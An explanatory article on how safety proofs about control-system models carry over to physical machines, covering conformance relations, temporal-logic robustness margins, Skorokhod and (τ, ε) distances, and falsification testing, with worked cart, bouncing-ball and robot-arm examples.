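# Conformance between simulation models and hardware: when a proof about the model holds for the machine

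## What a proof about a model says about the machine

Engineers can try to prove mathematically that a robot, an aircraft or a car will stay out of danger. The proof is about equations that only approximate the machine. Joints may have friction that nobody modelled, motors may respond late, or a load may be heavier than specified. Research on conformance concerns how far a machine can depart from its equations before the proof stops applying, and how to find out.

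### Plant, controller and closed loop

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system being controlled. The controller, nearly always software, reads the plant's sensors and computes the next command. The plant and controller form a closed loop when they are connected so that each acts on the other. One run of the loop produces a trajectory, or trace: the sequence of states (positions, speeds and so on) or of measured outputs.

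Take a cart on a straight track that must stay within 1 m of the track's centre. Its state x is its position in metres, with zero at the centre, and its engineers model the plant as

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.14.

Here x⁺ is the position one time step later and u is the command. The disturbance w may take any value in its range and may change at every step. It stands for gusts, friction and whatever else the engineers left out. Without w, the equation is the nominal model, their best single prediction; the range of w is the uncertainty set, their allowance for being wrong. With no command the cart runs away from the centre, 20% further out at each step. The controller u = −0.4x pushes it back, which gives the closed loop

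x⁺ = 0.8x + w.

The controller can be a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial on checking such controllers, writes the closed loop as g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where π is the network and f is the model of the plant. The weights are stored in a file, and a verification program can work with the same ones the machine will use, whereas f is an estimate of the physics. So even when the network has millions of weights, doubt about whether a proof applies to the machine comes mostly from f and from the sensors and timing that f leaves out.

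### What a safety proof establishes

The reachable set of a system at a given time contains every state the system can reach at that time under its allowed uncertainty. Suppose the cart starts somewhere between −0.7 and 0.7 m. After one step its distance from the centre is at most 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.14 = 0.7 m, so the reachable set is again the interval from −0.7 to 0.7 m. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the modelled cart never gets further than 0.7 m from the centre, well inside the 1 m limit.

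That short argument covers infinitely many trajectories, which no finite number of simulations could do. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes such safety claims as P → [α]Q, which means that if P holds at the start, then Q holds after all runs of the system α. For the cart, P is "the start lies within 0.7 m of the centre" and Q is "the position lies within 1 m of the centre".

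In general, nobody can compute the exact reachable set of a nonlinear plant model with a neural network in the loop. Verification programs instead compute, step by step, a larger set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the program then checks whether this larger set touches the unsafe region. If it doesn't, the modelled loop is safe, but if it does, the loop may be unsafe or the set may just be too large.

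The cart shows how easily the computed reachable set can be too big. A crude program might bound 1.2x by 0.84 and u by 0.28, then add up all the terms to get 0.84 + 0.28 + 0.14 = 1.26 m, ignoring the fact that u always opposes x. It would then fail to prove the controller safe, even though the controller never lets the modelled cart past 0.7 m. Early tools for neural-network loops often had this problem, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). The error is at least a cautious one, because overestimating the reachable set can lead a program to reject a safe controller but not to pass an unsafe one.

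Platzer illustrates the limits of a proof about a model with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that mix software and physics. Renaming its input file for a bouncing ball from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx does not stop the proof from succeeding, but the proof does not make any car safer. Platzer distinguishes showing that the controller works in the model, which a proof does, from showing that the model suitably covers all real behaviour, which it does not do.

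The ball file assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces, and proves from this that the ball never rises above the height it was dropped from. Real balls do lose speed. They also stay below their starting height, so the conclusion is true, but this proof is no reason to believe it. When a model doesn't match the machine, a proof about the model no longer supports the conclusion about the machine, though that conclusion may still be true.

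Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, complains that existing verification methods prove properties of models without stating when the guarantees hold for physical hardware. This fairly describes many safety proofs but is less fair to the field as a whole, since conformance research exists to supply those conditions.

### Requirements with a number attached

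"Stay within 1 m" is a simple requirement, and others involve deadlines. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for both. Its formulas start from comparisons such as x < 1, join them with "and", "or" and "not", and add operators that range over a window of time. Two formulas for the cart, with time counted in steps, are

- always[0,4] (|x| < 1): at every step from 0 to 4 the cart is within 1 m of the centre;
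- eventually[0,4] (|x| < 0.5): at some step from 0 to 4 the cart is within half a metre of the centre.

A yes-or-no check of whether a run satisfies a formula does not show how close the result was. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, compare two signals that both obey the rule "after falling below −10, rise above 10 within 2 time units". One of them barely does, and a little noise is enough to make it break the rule. They therefore define a robustness value, which is positive when a run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and whose size measures by how much.

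*Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) gives the full rules for computing it. A comparison x < c has the value c − x. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. |x| < 1 means that x < 1 and −x < 1, so its value is 1 − |x|.

Suppose the cart starts at 0.70 m and the disturbances over four steps are 0.04, −0.08, −0.07 and 0.10 m. The closed-loop equation then gives this trajectory:

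| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position (m) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Value of "within 1 m" | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Value of "within 0.5 m" | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The robustness value of the "always" formula is the smallest entry in its row, 0.30. The robustness value of the "eventually" formula is the largest entry in its row, 0.25. The trajectory satisfies both formulas.

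Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a trajectory has a positive robustness value, any other trajectory that stays closer to it than that value at every moment also satisfies the formula. So a second cart whose position is always less than 0.25 m from the one in the table also gets within half a metre of the centre in time.

A proof must cover every trajectory of the verified model, so the margin is the smallest robustness value among them. For the safety formula, the worst trajectory sits at 0.7 m, so the margin is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 m. For the "eventually" formula, the worst case is a steady disturbance of 0.14 m, which holds a cart that starts at 0.7 m in place, because 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.14 = 0.7. The robustness value of that run is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The modelled cart is therefore not guaranteed to reach the middle of the track within four steps, even though the run in the table did so comfortably.

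### When the proof carries over

With a margin in hand, the question about the machine becomes an inequality. The proof carries over if

margin > effect of the model error.

The right-hand side is a distance between trajectories. The modelled cart stays within 0.7 m of the centre, so if each run of the real cart can be matched with a run of the verified model whose position never differs from it by more than δ metres, the real cart stays within 0.7 + δ metres. If δ is below 0.3, the real cart keeps to its limit. Fainekos and Pappas state the general rule that if a signal has a robustness value greater than δ, every signal that stays δ-close to it satisfies the specification. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the word transference for inferring from a property of one system that another has the same, or nearly the same,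 property.

The model's error at each step must be much smaller than the 0.3 m, because the loop feeds each error into the next position and the errors accumulate.

Somebody still has to establish how the real cart relates to the modelled one. A conformance relation states precisely how the behaviours of a model and a target system must be related. The target system is the one the proof should cover, usually the physical machine and sometimes a detailed simulator. The survey *Model conformance for cyber-physical systems* (2019) covers many such relations. For transferring a proof to the target system, conformance claims fall into three kinds.

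**Worst-case containment** means that the model can do everything the machine can do. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, define one version through reachable sets. The model's set of reachable outputs must enclose the machine's at every time step, for every starting state and input sequence under which the machine can operate. Containment holds for the cart if each real step lands within 0.14 m of the position that the nominal model predicts. The disturbance w then accounts for all of the model error, so nothing has to be subtracted from the margin, and the real cart stays within 0.7 m just as the modelled one does. Enclosing the reachable sets is enough for safety, but for timed requirements like the "eventually" formula, the model generally has to reproduce whole trajectories. Achieving containment can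 require a wider range for w, which enlarges the model's reachable set and so shrinks the margin that the proof can deliver.

**A distance bound** allows the machine to do things that the model cannot, provided that it always stays close to the model's prediction. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) argue for this kind of claim in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* because industrial design tools mostly use deterministic models, which produce a single trajectory for each starting state and input, and a real machine will hardly ever follow that trajectory exactly. The distance between the two is the δ in the inequality, and it is subtracted from the margin.

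Qin and colleagues replace the guarantee that the machine always stays within a given distance of the model with a statistical bound, which gives a minimum probability that it does. If a new run of the cart stays within 0.2 m of the model's prediction with probability at least 95%, then the run is safe with at least that probability. The bound applies only to runs that arise in the same way as those used to estimate it, so it doesn't cover an opponent who deliberately picks the worst input.

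Abbas and colleagues give three reasons to compare the machine with the model rather than check it directly against the specification. A component from an outside supplier may allow too little observation for formal checking. Parts of a specification often exist only in plain language. A complex machine also has much behaviour that no specification mentions, so it can meet every written requirement and still do something nobody wants. The last reason seems the strongest, although it supports testing the machine's closeness to the model in addition to checking the machine against the specification, not instead of it.

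### Why measurements cannot prove containment

Containment is the most convenient of these claims, but measurements alone cannot establish it. Lützow and colleagues state that the exact relations "cannot be certified from finite data". A test case is one starting state and one input sequence, run on the target system and predicted by the model. The cart has infinitely many possible test cases, and engineers can run only finitely many. Repeating one test case does not show all its possible trajectories either, because gusts and friction vary between runs and each run shows only one trajectory.

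Suppose engineers record a million steps of the real cart, and every one lands within 0.12 m of the nominal prediction. A second cart is identical except for a bad joint in the rail 0.65 m from the centre. Any step that begins within a millimetre of the joint throws the cart an extra 0.5 m outwards, to about 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.5 = 1.02 m. If none of the recorded steps began there, the records fit both carts, even though the second can leave the safe zone. Recorded steps can't prove a worst-case distance bound either, since it too covers every start and every input.

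*Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2025) calls a model unfalsified if it agrees with all the data so far. The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observation can refute a scientific theory but never conclusively confirm it. The paper also proves that the smallest uncertainty able to explain a data set can only stay the same or grow as more data arrive. For the cart, the largest recorded disturbance might be 0.12 m today and 0.13 m next month, and the records can never show that it has stopped growing.

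A single reliable recording of a step that lands 0.16 m from the prediction disproves containment for the cart's model. The cart may still be safe, because such a step from 0.7 m takes it to 0.72 m at worst, which leaves most of the margin.

Proving a claim about every run from finite data therefore requires an assumption from outside the data. A physical argument might limit how sharply the model error can change between neighbouring positions, which would rule out a millimetre-wide bad joint. Statistical guarantees instead assume that future runs resemble the recorded ones, and they give only a probability.

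Platzer describes another approach, checking the model while the machine is running. ModelPlex derives a monitor from the safety proof, and the monitor compares each observed step with what the model allows. For the cart, it would test whether the new position lies within 0.14 m of 0.8 times the old one. As long as every step passes, the run so far is also a run of the model, and the proof covers it. When a step fails, a fallback controller takes over, but by then the cart has already done something the proof doesn't cover. A real ball fails the monitors for Platzer's bouncing-ball model because it comes back up more slowly than the model allows.

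## Measuring how far apart two trajectories are

The δ in the cart example is a pointwise distance, the largest gap between two trajectories at any single moment. For signals x and y lasting T seconds, it is the largest value of |x(t) − y(t)| for t between 0 and T. A computer can find this distance in one pass over the data, and it suits slow, smooth motion like the cart's. It works badly for machines that hit things, change gear or open valves, because a small error in the timing of a jump makes the distance as large as the jump itself.

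### A bounce that comes slightly late

*Conformance Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mohaqeqi, Mousavi and Taha, 2014) uses a bouncing ball as its running example. In the model, the height changes at rate v, gravity reduces v at rate g, and at each impact v becomes −ρv, where ρ is below 1 because the ball loses speed. With g = 10 m/s², ρ = 0.8 and a drop from 5 m, the model's ball lands after 1 s at 10 m/s and leaves the floor at 8 m/s.

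Now suppose the gripper on the real machine lets go 0.01 s late, and everything else matches the model exactly. The real ball lands at 1.01 s. With upward velocities counted as positive, the two balls compare as follows:

| Time (s) | Model's ball (m/s) | Real ball (m/s) | Difference (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | −9.90 | −9.80 | 0.1 |
| 1.005 | 7.95 | −9.95 | 17.9 |
| 1.020 | 7.80 | 7.90 | 0.1 |

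For a hundredth of a second the model's ball is already rising while the real one is still falling. The pointwise distance between the velocities is therefore 17.9 m/s, although the two motions are the same apart from the delay and the heights never differ by more than 10 cm. A better gripper that cut the delay to 0.001 s would raise the distance to 17.99 m/s, even closer to the full jump of 18 m/s.

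This makes the inequality between margin and model error useless. If the ball must always stay below 12 m/s, the model's top speed of 10 m/s leaves a margin of 2 m/s. The real ball never exceeds 10 m/s either, so it meets the requirement, but the inequality can't be used to prove this because the error of 17.9 m/s is larger than the margin.

One remedy is to slide one whole signal along the time axis before comparing. This works for a late release but fails if the real ball is also slightly bouncier than the model's. With ρ = 0.81 and an on-time release, the real ball lands at 1.00, 2.62 and 3.93 s, against 1.00, 2.60 and 3.88 s in the model, so no single shift lines up all three impacts. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, point out that varying shifts are common in practice. They arise, for example, when two simulators use different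 time steps or when a component has an irregular delay.

### Separate tolerances for time and value

Abbas and colleagues let a sample of one signal match a sample that the other signal reaches slightly earlier or later. Each sample has a value y and a time stamp (t, j), where t is the time and j counts the jumps so far, such as bounces or gear changes. The comparison has four settings: a test duration T, a maximum number of jumps J, a time tolerance τ and a value tolerance ε. Two trajectories are (T, J, (τ, ε))-close if every sample (t, j, y) of either one, with t ≤ T and j ≤ J, has a partner (s, j, y′) in the other such that

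|t − s| < τ and ‖y − y′‖ < ε.

The double bars stand for the size of the difference when the output has several components. Partners must have the same jump count j. If the jumps are unobservable, every sample gets the same j, so this condition always holds. When T and J are clear from context, we can shorten the name to (τ, ε)-closeness.

Suppose a test of the two balls lasts 1.5 s, with a sample every 0.01 s and τ = 0.02 s. Each velocity in the model's record appears again 0.01 s later in the real ball's record, except the last, which would appear only after the test ends. At the end of the test, the model's ball is rising at 3.0 m/s and the real ball at 3.1 m/s. The two trajectories are therefore close for any ε above 0.1 m/s, whereas the pointwise distance was 17.9 m/s.

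The definition adapts an older one for hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with jumps. The older definition used a single number for both tolerances. Abbas and colleagues used a separate number for each because outputs and times can have very different sizes. For example, an engine's speed runs to thousands of revolutions per minute, while the delays that matter may be milliseconds.

Time tolerance can also determine whether a test on real hardware detects a violation. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2020) studies diesel cars with software that cheats in emissions tests, which may keep emissions low only when it recognises the official driving cycle. Investigators therefore drive the official cycle and a slightly altered one, and check that similar driving gives similar emissions. But human drivers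 run a little early or late, and while a car is accelerating, a small delay makes a large pointwise difference in speed. A pointwise test then treats the two drives as dissimilar and allows any difference in emissions. With a time tolerance, Biewer and colleagues flagged a case of cheating that the pointwise definition missed.

Aerts, Mousavi and Reniers avoid having to choose both τ and ε in *A Tool Prototype for Model-Based Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They fix τ and report the smallest ε that works, which they call the conformance degree. For two recorded signals, the calculation takes each sample in either signal and finds the smallest difference between its value and those of the other signal's samples within τ. The conformance degree is the largest of these differences. The formula in Abbas and colleagues' paper swaps the minimum and maximum, which contradicts their own definition.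 Raising τ can only lower the conformance degree or leave it unchanged, so the full result is a curve showing the trade-off between timing and accuracy.

### When the order of events matters

(τ, ε)-closeness has a weakness, because each sample finds its partner independently of all the others. Take a robot hand that sways sideways, with its position in centimetres and right as positive:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
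|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's hand (cm) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Real hand (cm) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The model's hand goes right and then left, while the real hand goes left and then right. If the model's hand is weaving between two pegs, the real hand may hit both. Yet with τ = 0.2 s, every sample has an exact match in the other trajectory. The model's 1 cm at 0.1 s pairs with the real hand's 1 cm at 0.2 s, and the model's −1 cm at 0.2 s pairs with the real hand's −1 cm at 0.1 s. The two trajectories are therefore close for every positive ε. With τ = 0.05 s, each sample can pair only with the simultaneous one, and the smallest workable ε rises to 2 cm.

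The jump count prevents this kind of swap across a jump, because paired points must have the same j, but it doesn't prevent swaps within a smooth stretch of motion such as the hand's. Khakpour and Mousavi remove the count in *Notions of Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* because they consider it too strict, and it does seem harsh to fail a machine for one extra tiny bounce. But without the count, nothing in the definition preserves the order of events.

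Deshmukh and colleagues enforce the order with retimings. A retiming r is a continuous, strictly increasing function that maps each moment t of one signal to a moment r(t) of the other and covers the other signal from start to finish. They compare retiming to stretching and squeezing a timeline without breaking it. All the values still occur in the same order but at different times.

Every retiming has two costs, the largest shift in time and the largest remaining difference in value. The Skorokhod distance takes the worse of the two costs and looks for the retiming that makes it as small as possible:

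D(x, y) = inf over r of max( sup |r(t) − t| , sup |x(t) − y(r(t))| ).

Here "sup" is the largest value over the whole test and "inf" is the lowest value that retimings can approach. Since the formula compares a time with a value, engineers first rescale both so that one unit of delay is as undesirable as one unit of output error.

For the robot hand, we join the samples with straight lines and count one second as one centimetre. Shifting by 0.1 s pairs the model's swing to the right with the real hand's. The swings to the left are then at opposite ends of the test, and each pairs with a moment when the other hand is in the centre, 1 cm away. The time difference is 0.1 and the largest position difference is 1, so the distance is at most 1.

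No retiming gives a smaller distance. The model's hand is right of centre only before 0.15 s and left of centre only after it. To get the difference in value below 1 cm, a retiming would have to pair the real hand's −1 with a moment after 0.15 s and its +1 with a moment before 0.15 s. But the real hand reaches −1 first, so the retiming would have to run backwards. The Skorokhod distance is therefore exactly 1.

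| Comparison of the two hands | Shift allowed | Smallest value tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | none | 2 cm |
| Skorokhod | up to 0.2 s | 1 cm |
| (τ, ε)-closeness | up to 0.2 s | 0 cm |

Biewer and colleagues state that this ranking holds for any two signals at the same tolerances, so a pair that passes the pointwise test also passes the Skorokhod test, and a pair that passes the Skorokhod test also passes the (τ, ε) test without jump counts. For the two balls, where order does not matter, the Skorokhod distance between the velocities is 0.1 if 1 s counts the same as 1 m/s, which agrees with (τ, ε)-closeness. The Skorokhod metric therefore looks like the better default for a machine that must do things in sequence, and it also preserves logical requirements more fully.

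Allowing retimings makes the distance slower to compute, because the program has to consider many of them. For signals made of straight segments, Deshmukh and colleagues test whether the distance is below a given δ in time proportional to the product of the two numbers of segments, then narrow down the distance by trying different values of δ. To speed this up, they set a window W and pair a segment only with segments at most W places away. The running time then grows in proportion to the length of the signals.

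One test compared a simulation of two water tanks that share an inlet pipe with a version in which the pipe switches late. Each signal had 2,001 points. With a window of 20, computing one distance took 0.81 s, and the average distance over 64 runs was 8.58. With a window of 100, it took 3.77 s, and the average fell to 7.72 because a wider window allows better matches. At that width, the distance was up to 38% lower than the pointwise distance.

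### From two runs to two systems

All of these measure the distance between two runs. The distance between two systems is the largest distance that any starting state and input can produce between their runs. Nobody can try every input, so engineers use an optimiser to look for one that drives the runs far apart. This is called conformance testing by falsification, because engineers are trying to falsify the claim that the two systems stay close. The method needs only recorded outputs, so either system can be a black box, including one that contains a neural network.

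In Deshmukh and colleagues' version, the steps are:

1. Describe each input signal by a few numbers with allowed ranges. The signal is a weighted sum of fixed curves, and the numbers are the weights.
2. Choose an input at random and run both systems on it.
3. Compute the Skorokhod distance between the two outputs.
4. Let the optimiser propose a new input on the basis of the distances so far, and repeat. They use the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no derivatives. It keeps a small group of trial points and keeps replacing the worst of them.
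5. Stop when the distance exceeds the tolerance, or when the budget of runs is used up.

Abbas and colleagues turn the problem into one that an existing program, S-TaLiRo, can solve. For fixed τ and ε, they write (τ, ε)-closeness as a temporal logic formula, which is true when, at every moment, each output is within ε of at least one copy of the other shifted slightly in time. The formula has a robustness value, as in the cart example. At each moment it is ε minus the gap to the best-matching copy, and the value for the whole run is the smallest of these. S-TaLiRo searches for the input that minimizes this value, and a negative value means that the two systems are not (τ, ε)-close. Repeating the search for different values of ε gives an estimate of the smallest ε for which they are close.

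They compared two versions of a car's fuel controller, one using look-up tables and the other using polynomials instead. For tests of 85 s with τ = 0.01, the smallest ε the search found was about 0.718. Another experiment compared a simple model of an automatic transmission with a commercial engine simulator that has 56 state variables. For tests of 104 s with τ = 0.0005, the search found an ε of 4.883 after 31 rounds. That number is hard to interpret because a single ε covers both engine speed in revolutions per minute and vehicle speed in miles per hour. Khakpour and Mousavi suggest a separate tolerance for each variable.

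Deshmukh and colleagues rescaled their signals first, so their results are easier to read. In the table, a distance of 1 corresponds to either of the two amounts in the second column.

| Systems compared | Distance of 1 means | Largest distance found | Simulations | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pitch: continuous controller against a digital one that acts every 0.01 s | 0.5 s or 0.08 rad | 0.012 | 104 | 232 |
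| The same, acting every 0.3 s | as above | 0.39 | 104 | 45 |
| The same, acting every 0.5 s | as above | 1.51 | 101 | 40 |
| Engine air-fuel control at 1,000 rpm: full equations against polynomials | 0.5 s or 10% of the target ratio | 0.31 | 700 | 544 |
| Engine speed control: two methods of numerical integration | 0.1 s or 1% of the output range | 1.04 | 296 | 677 |

The times for the aircraft cover only the distance calculations, while those for the engines cover the whole search. The tolerance was 1 throughout. The digital pitch controller stays within it when acting every 0.3 s but exceeds it at 0.5 s, a result a designer can use. The last row is the most surprising, because the two systems have identical equations and differ only in how the controller's software adds up an integral. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the distance for the air-fuel controller as high, and argue from it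 that checking both versions against the same requirements may miss real differences. Their point is reasonable, but 0.31 is less than a third of their own tolerance, so this example supports it only weakly.

### Why the search can miss the worst case

The distance between two systems is at least as large as the distance between any two of their runs, so the largest gap the search has found is the best lower bound available. To carry a proof over to the machine, engineers need an upper bound on δ. If the margin is 0.3 m and the search finds a pointwise distance of 0.35 m, the inequality fails, but finding only 0.2 m doesn't show that it holds, because an untried input may be worse.

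A search can miss a violation that exists. Abbas and colleagues made 15 altered versions of a navigation benchmark, a system with 16 operating modes. Whenever the original and the altered version were in different modes, they had to return to the same mode within 0.5 s. Each altered version was searched 20 times, with up to 500 tests per search. For three versions, every search found a violation on its first test. For another, only 13 of the 20 searches found one, and the other seven missed it.

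Tests are most likely to miss a fault when it is narrow. The cart's bad rail joint affects a strip only 2 mm wide in a range of 1,400 mm, so there is about an 87% chance that 100 one-step tests from random starting positions will all miss it. An optimiser hardly improves the odds, because the distance looks the same everywhere outside the strip and so gives the optimiser no slope to follow.

Even on less extreme problems, an optimiser can get stuck on an input that is worse than all its neighbours but far from the worst overall. For this reason Abbas and colleagues prefer simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a step in the wrong direction to escape such traps. In theory the probability that it finds an existing violation tends to 1 as the search goes on, but this gives little assurance about a search that stops after 500 tests. Either method covers only inputs that the few chosen numbers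 can describe.

Even the lower bound needs qualifying, because Deshmukh and colleagues' window rules out some retimings, so the distance they compute for a pair of runs can be too high. In the water-tank test, the average distance was 11% higher with the narrowest window than with the widest, on the same runs. Sampling adds another error, since a signal may deviate from the straight lines between samples. Deshmukh and colleagues account for this by adding twice the largest distance between a signal and its straight-line version. Araujo, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) found that whether a verdict of (τ, ε)-conformance is sound depends on the sampling rate and the system's dynamics. They use reachable sets to calculate how much error to allow for.

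In all these experiments, both systems were simulations. On a physical machine, 700 runs of 10 s each would take almost two hours, plus the time to reset the machine between runs. It is also hard to start a machine twice from exactly the same state. And because the machine's response varies from run to run, an apparent improvement in the optimiser's search may be noise. *Temporal and Spatial Fault Detection for Connected Cyber-Physical Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Nejati, 2025) extends (τ, ε)-closeness to systems with random behaviour by comparing probability distributions instead of single values.

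Aerts and colleagues point out that some inputs make sense only in certain modes. If the model is close to switching modes, a machine that is slightly early or late may be in the wrong mode when the next input arrives, which makes the test invalid. Their tool therefore generates only tests that stay clear of the switching points by the chosen tolerances, but these tests also avoid the moments when small timing errors may matter most.

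### Hybrid input-output conformance

Computer scientists had a different notion of conformance before these distances came into use. In hybrid input-output conformance, which Michiel van Osch introduced in 2006, there are no tolerances. The specification is a model that may allow several responses to the same input. The implementation conforms if two conditions hold after every sequence of events that the specification allows:

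- every discrete output that the implementation can produce next, such as a message or an alarm, is one that the specification allows;
- every continuous motion that the implementation can follow next is one that the specification allows, wherever the specification covers that input.

This is close to worst-case containment. A model with a range of disturbances, like the cart's |w| ≤ 0.14, can pass because any response in its range is acceptable, whereas the nominal model alone would fail at the first gust.

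Abbas and colleagues wrote that this relation is simply (τ, ε)-closeness with both tolerances at zero, once inputs and outputs are told apart. Mohaqeqi and colleagues set out to prove the remark and found that it holds only under five assumptions:

- neither system has visible discrete actions;
- both accept any input at any time;
- there is one starting state;
- both are deterministic, so that each input gives exactly one output;
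- inputs that agree at the sampled moments give the same output.

Conformance must also hold in both directions, whereas van Osch's relation allows an implementation to do less than its specification permits. These assumptions remove most of his relation's appeal. In practice, the two notions differ because specifications leave some things open and machines are not deterministic.

Van Osch's relation can handle messages, choices and incomplete specifications, but it requires an exact match between machine and model, which no physical machine achieves. Abbas and colleagues object that his method has no sensible way to choose from infinitely many tests. Their notion allows for error and comes with a search method, but it assumes a deterministic model that covers every input. *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* (Mohaqeqi and Mousavi, 2016) outlines a combination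 of the two that compares discrete actions and, approximately, sampled continuous motion.

Khakpour and Mousavi point out that the tolerances in (τ, ε)-conformance add up when engineers work through a chain of models, say from a simple one used for the proof to a detailed simulator and then to the machine. If the simple model and the simulator are close for τ = 0.02 s and ε = 0.1 m, and the simulator and the machine are close for the same values, then the simple model and the machine are only guaranteed to be close for τ = 0.04 s and ε = 0.2 m.

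## How a safety margin carries a property to the machine

A safety property of the model also holds for the machine if the model satisfies it with a margin larger than the distance between their trajectories. This rule comes from Fainekos and Pappas, whose short proof shows which errors a margin can allow for.

### Why a small error costs only a little margin

We can write each comparison in a formula as f(x) > 0, where f(x) is its robustness value. For "within 1 m of the centre", f(x) = 1 − |x|. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for f if moving the state by some distance never changes f by more than L times that distance. For the cart, L = 1, because moving it by 10 cm changes its clearance by at most 10 cm.

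Suppose two trajectories x and y are never more than ε apart, and L is a Lipschitz constant for every comparison in the formula. Then their robustness values ρ(x) and ρ(y) satisfy

|ρ(x) − ρ(y)| ≤ Lε.

The proof starts with the comparisons and works outwards through the formula:

- At every moment the two states are at most ε apart, so each comparison's values differ by at most Lε.
- "Not" flips the sign of both values, which leaves the difference the same size.
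- "And", "or", "always" and "eventually" each pick the smallest or largest of several values, from the same time window for both trajectories. If none of those values changes by more than Lε, the smallest and the largest can't either.
- "Until", the logic's remaining operator, combines smallest and largest values in the same way.

A formula with a hundred comparisons loses no more margin than its most sensitive comparison does, because the losses do not add up.

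For the cart, L = 1, which confirms the earlier condition that any distance below the 0.3 m margin preserves the proof.

L is the most margin that a unit of trajectory error can remove, and it can be large. A car's gap to the vehicle ahead, for example, might have to exceed its braking distance, v²/(2a), with a = 6 m/s². At speeds up to 30 m/s, L with respect to speed is 30/6 = 5, so a speed error of 0.2 m/s can remove a metre of margin. Below 10 m/s, the same error removes at most a third of a metre. Calculating the loss only over the values that the two trajectories actually take, as Deshmukh and colleagues do, can therefore give a tighter bound.

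The machine may still have the property even if the distance exceeds the margin. Qin and colleagues compared two controllers for a simulated vehicle that had to pass through 50 regions on schedule. With 95% probability in each case, the first controller's robustness value was at least 0.30 and the two controllers' trajectories were at most 0.71 apart. These bounds guarantee only that the second controller's value is at least 0.30 − 0.71 = −0.41, which is too low to show that it meets the schedule. When they measured the second controller directly, its value was at least 0.11 with 95% probability, so it nearly always met the schedule.

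Their simulated F-16 is a more extreme case. They changed the gains of its controller and checked that the aircraft stayed above a minimum altitude. The distance between the two versions, averaged over the worst runs, was 200.3, but both had a robustness value of 62.3.

### When the machine runs early or late

The late bouncing ball shows that timing needs separate treatment, because no sensible margin in velocity can make up for an error in time. Suppose the ball must be rising faster than 7 m/s at some moment in the first 1.005 s. The model's ball leaves the floor at 8 m/s after 1 s, so its robustness value is 1. The real ball lands 0.01 s later, after the window has ended. Its highest velocity in the window is zero, at the start, so its robustness value is −7.

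Under (τ, ε)-closeness, samples match if they are less than τ apart in time and less than ε apart in value. If the model satisfies a formula, the machine therefore satisfies a relaxed version of it, in which the comparisons and time windows are easier to satisfy.

Suppose a robot arm's hand must come within 2 cm of a part at some moment between 1.0 and 1.5 s, and the real arm is close to the model with τ = 0.1 s and ε = 0.5 cm. The model meets the requirement at some sample, and the real arm has a matching sample less than 0.1 s earlier or later, where the distance is less than 0.5 cm larger. The real hand therefore comes within 2.5 cm of the part at some moment between 0.9 and 1.6 s. If the model's hand instead stays within 2 cm for the whole interval from 1.0 to 1.5 s, the real hand is guaranteed to stay within 2.5 cm only between 1.1 and 1.4 s. Every real sample in that shorter interval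 matches a model sample between 1.0 and 1.5 s, but a real sample at 1.45 s might match one at 1.54 s, outside the interval where the model's distance is known to be within 2 cm.

| If the model satisfies | the real arm satisfies |
|---|---|
| eventually[1.0, 1.5] (d < 2 cm) | eventually[0.9, 1.6] (d < 2.5 cm) |
| always[1.0, 1.5] (d < 2 cm) | always[1.1, 1.4] (d < 2.5 cm) |

In practice, engineers want the machine to meet the original requirement, so they prove a tighter one on the model. Proving eventually[1.1, 1.4] (d < 1.5 cm) on the model is enough to establish eventually[1.0, 1.5] (d < 2 cm) on the arm. This method fails if the original window is shorter than 2τ, which is 0.2 s here. For example, a window from 1.0 to 1.15 s would be empty after removing 0.1 s from each end.

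The time tolerance also lets the ball's speed limit of 12 m/s transfer from the model to the real ball, which was impossible with the pointwise distance of 17.9 m/s. Each sample of the real ball is matched to a sample in the model's record, where the speed never exceeds 10 m/s. With ε just above 0.1 m/s, the real ball's speed is at most about 10.1 m/s at every sample. The definition of closeness does not constrain the real ball between samples.

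Formulas about a sequence of events weaken more when they carry over to the machine. Suppose that in the model, the gripper closes within 0.5 s whenever the hand touches the part. On the real arm, the touch and the closing can each shift independently by up to 0.1 s in either direction. The proof then guarantees only that the gripper is closed at some moment between 0.2 s before the touch and 0.7 s after it, which still allows the gripper to close too early and knock the part away.

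*Towards composition of conformant systems* (Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) treats the freedom to reorder values as an advantage, because real implementations sometimes deliver samples late or out of order. That is a good reason to tolerate reordering in a data stream, but the requirement for a gripper is mostly about order.

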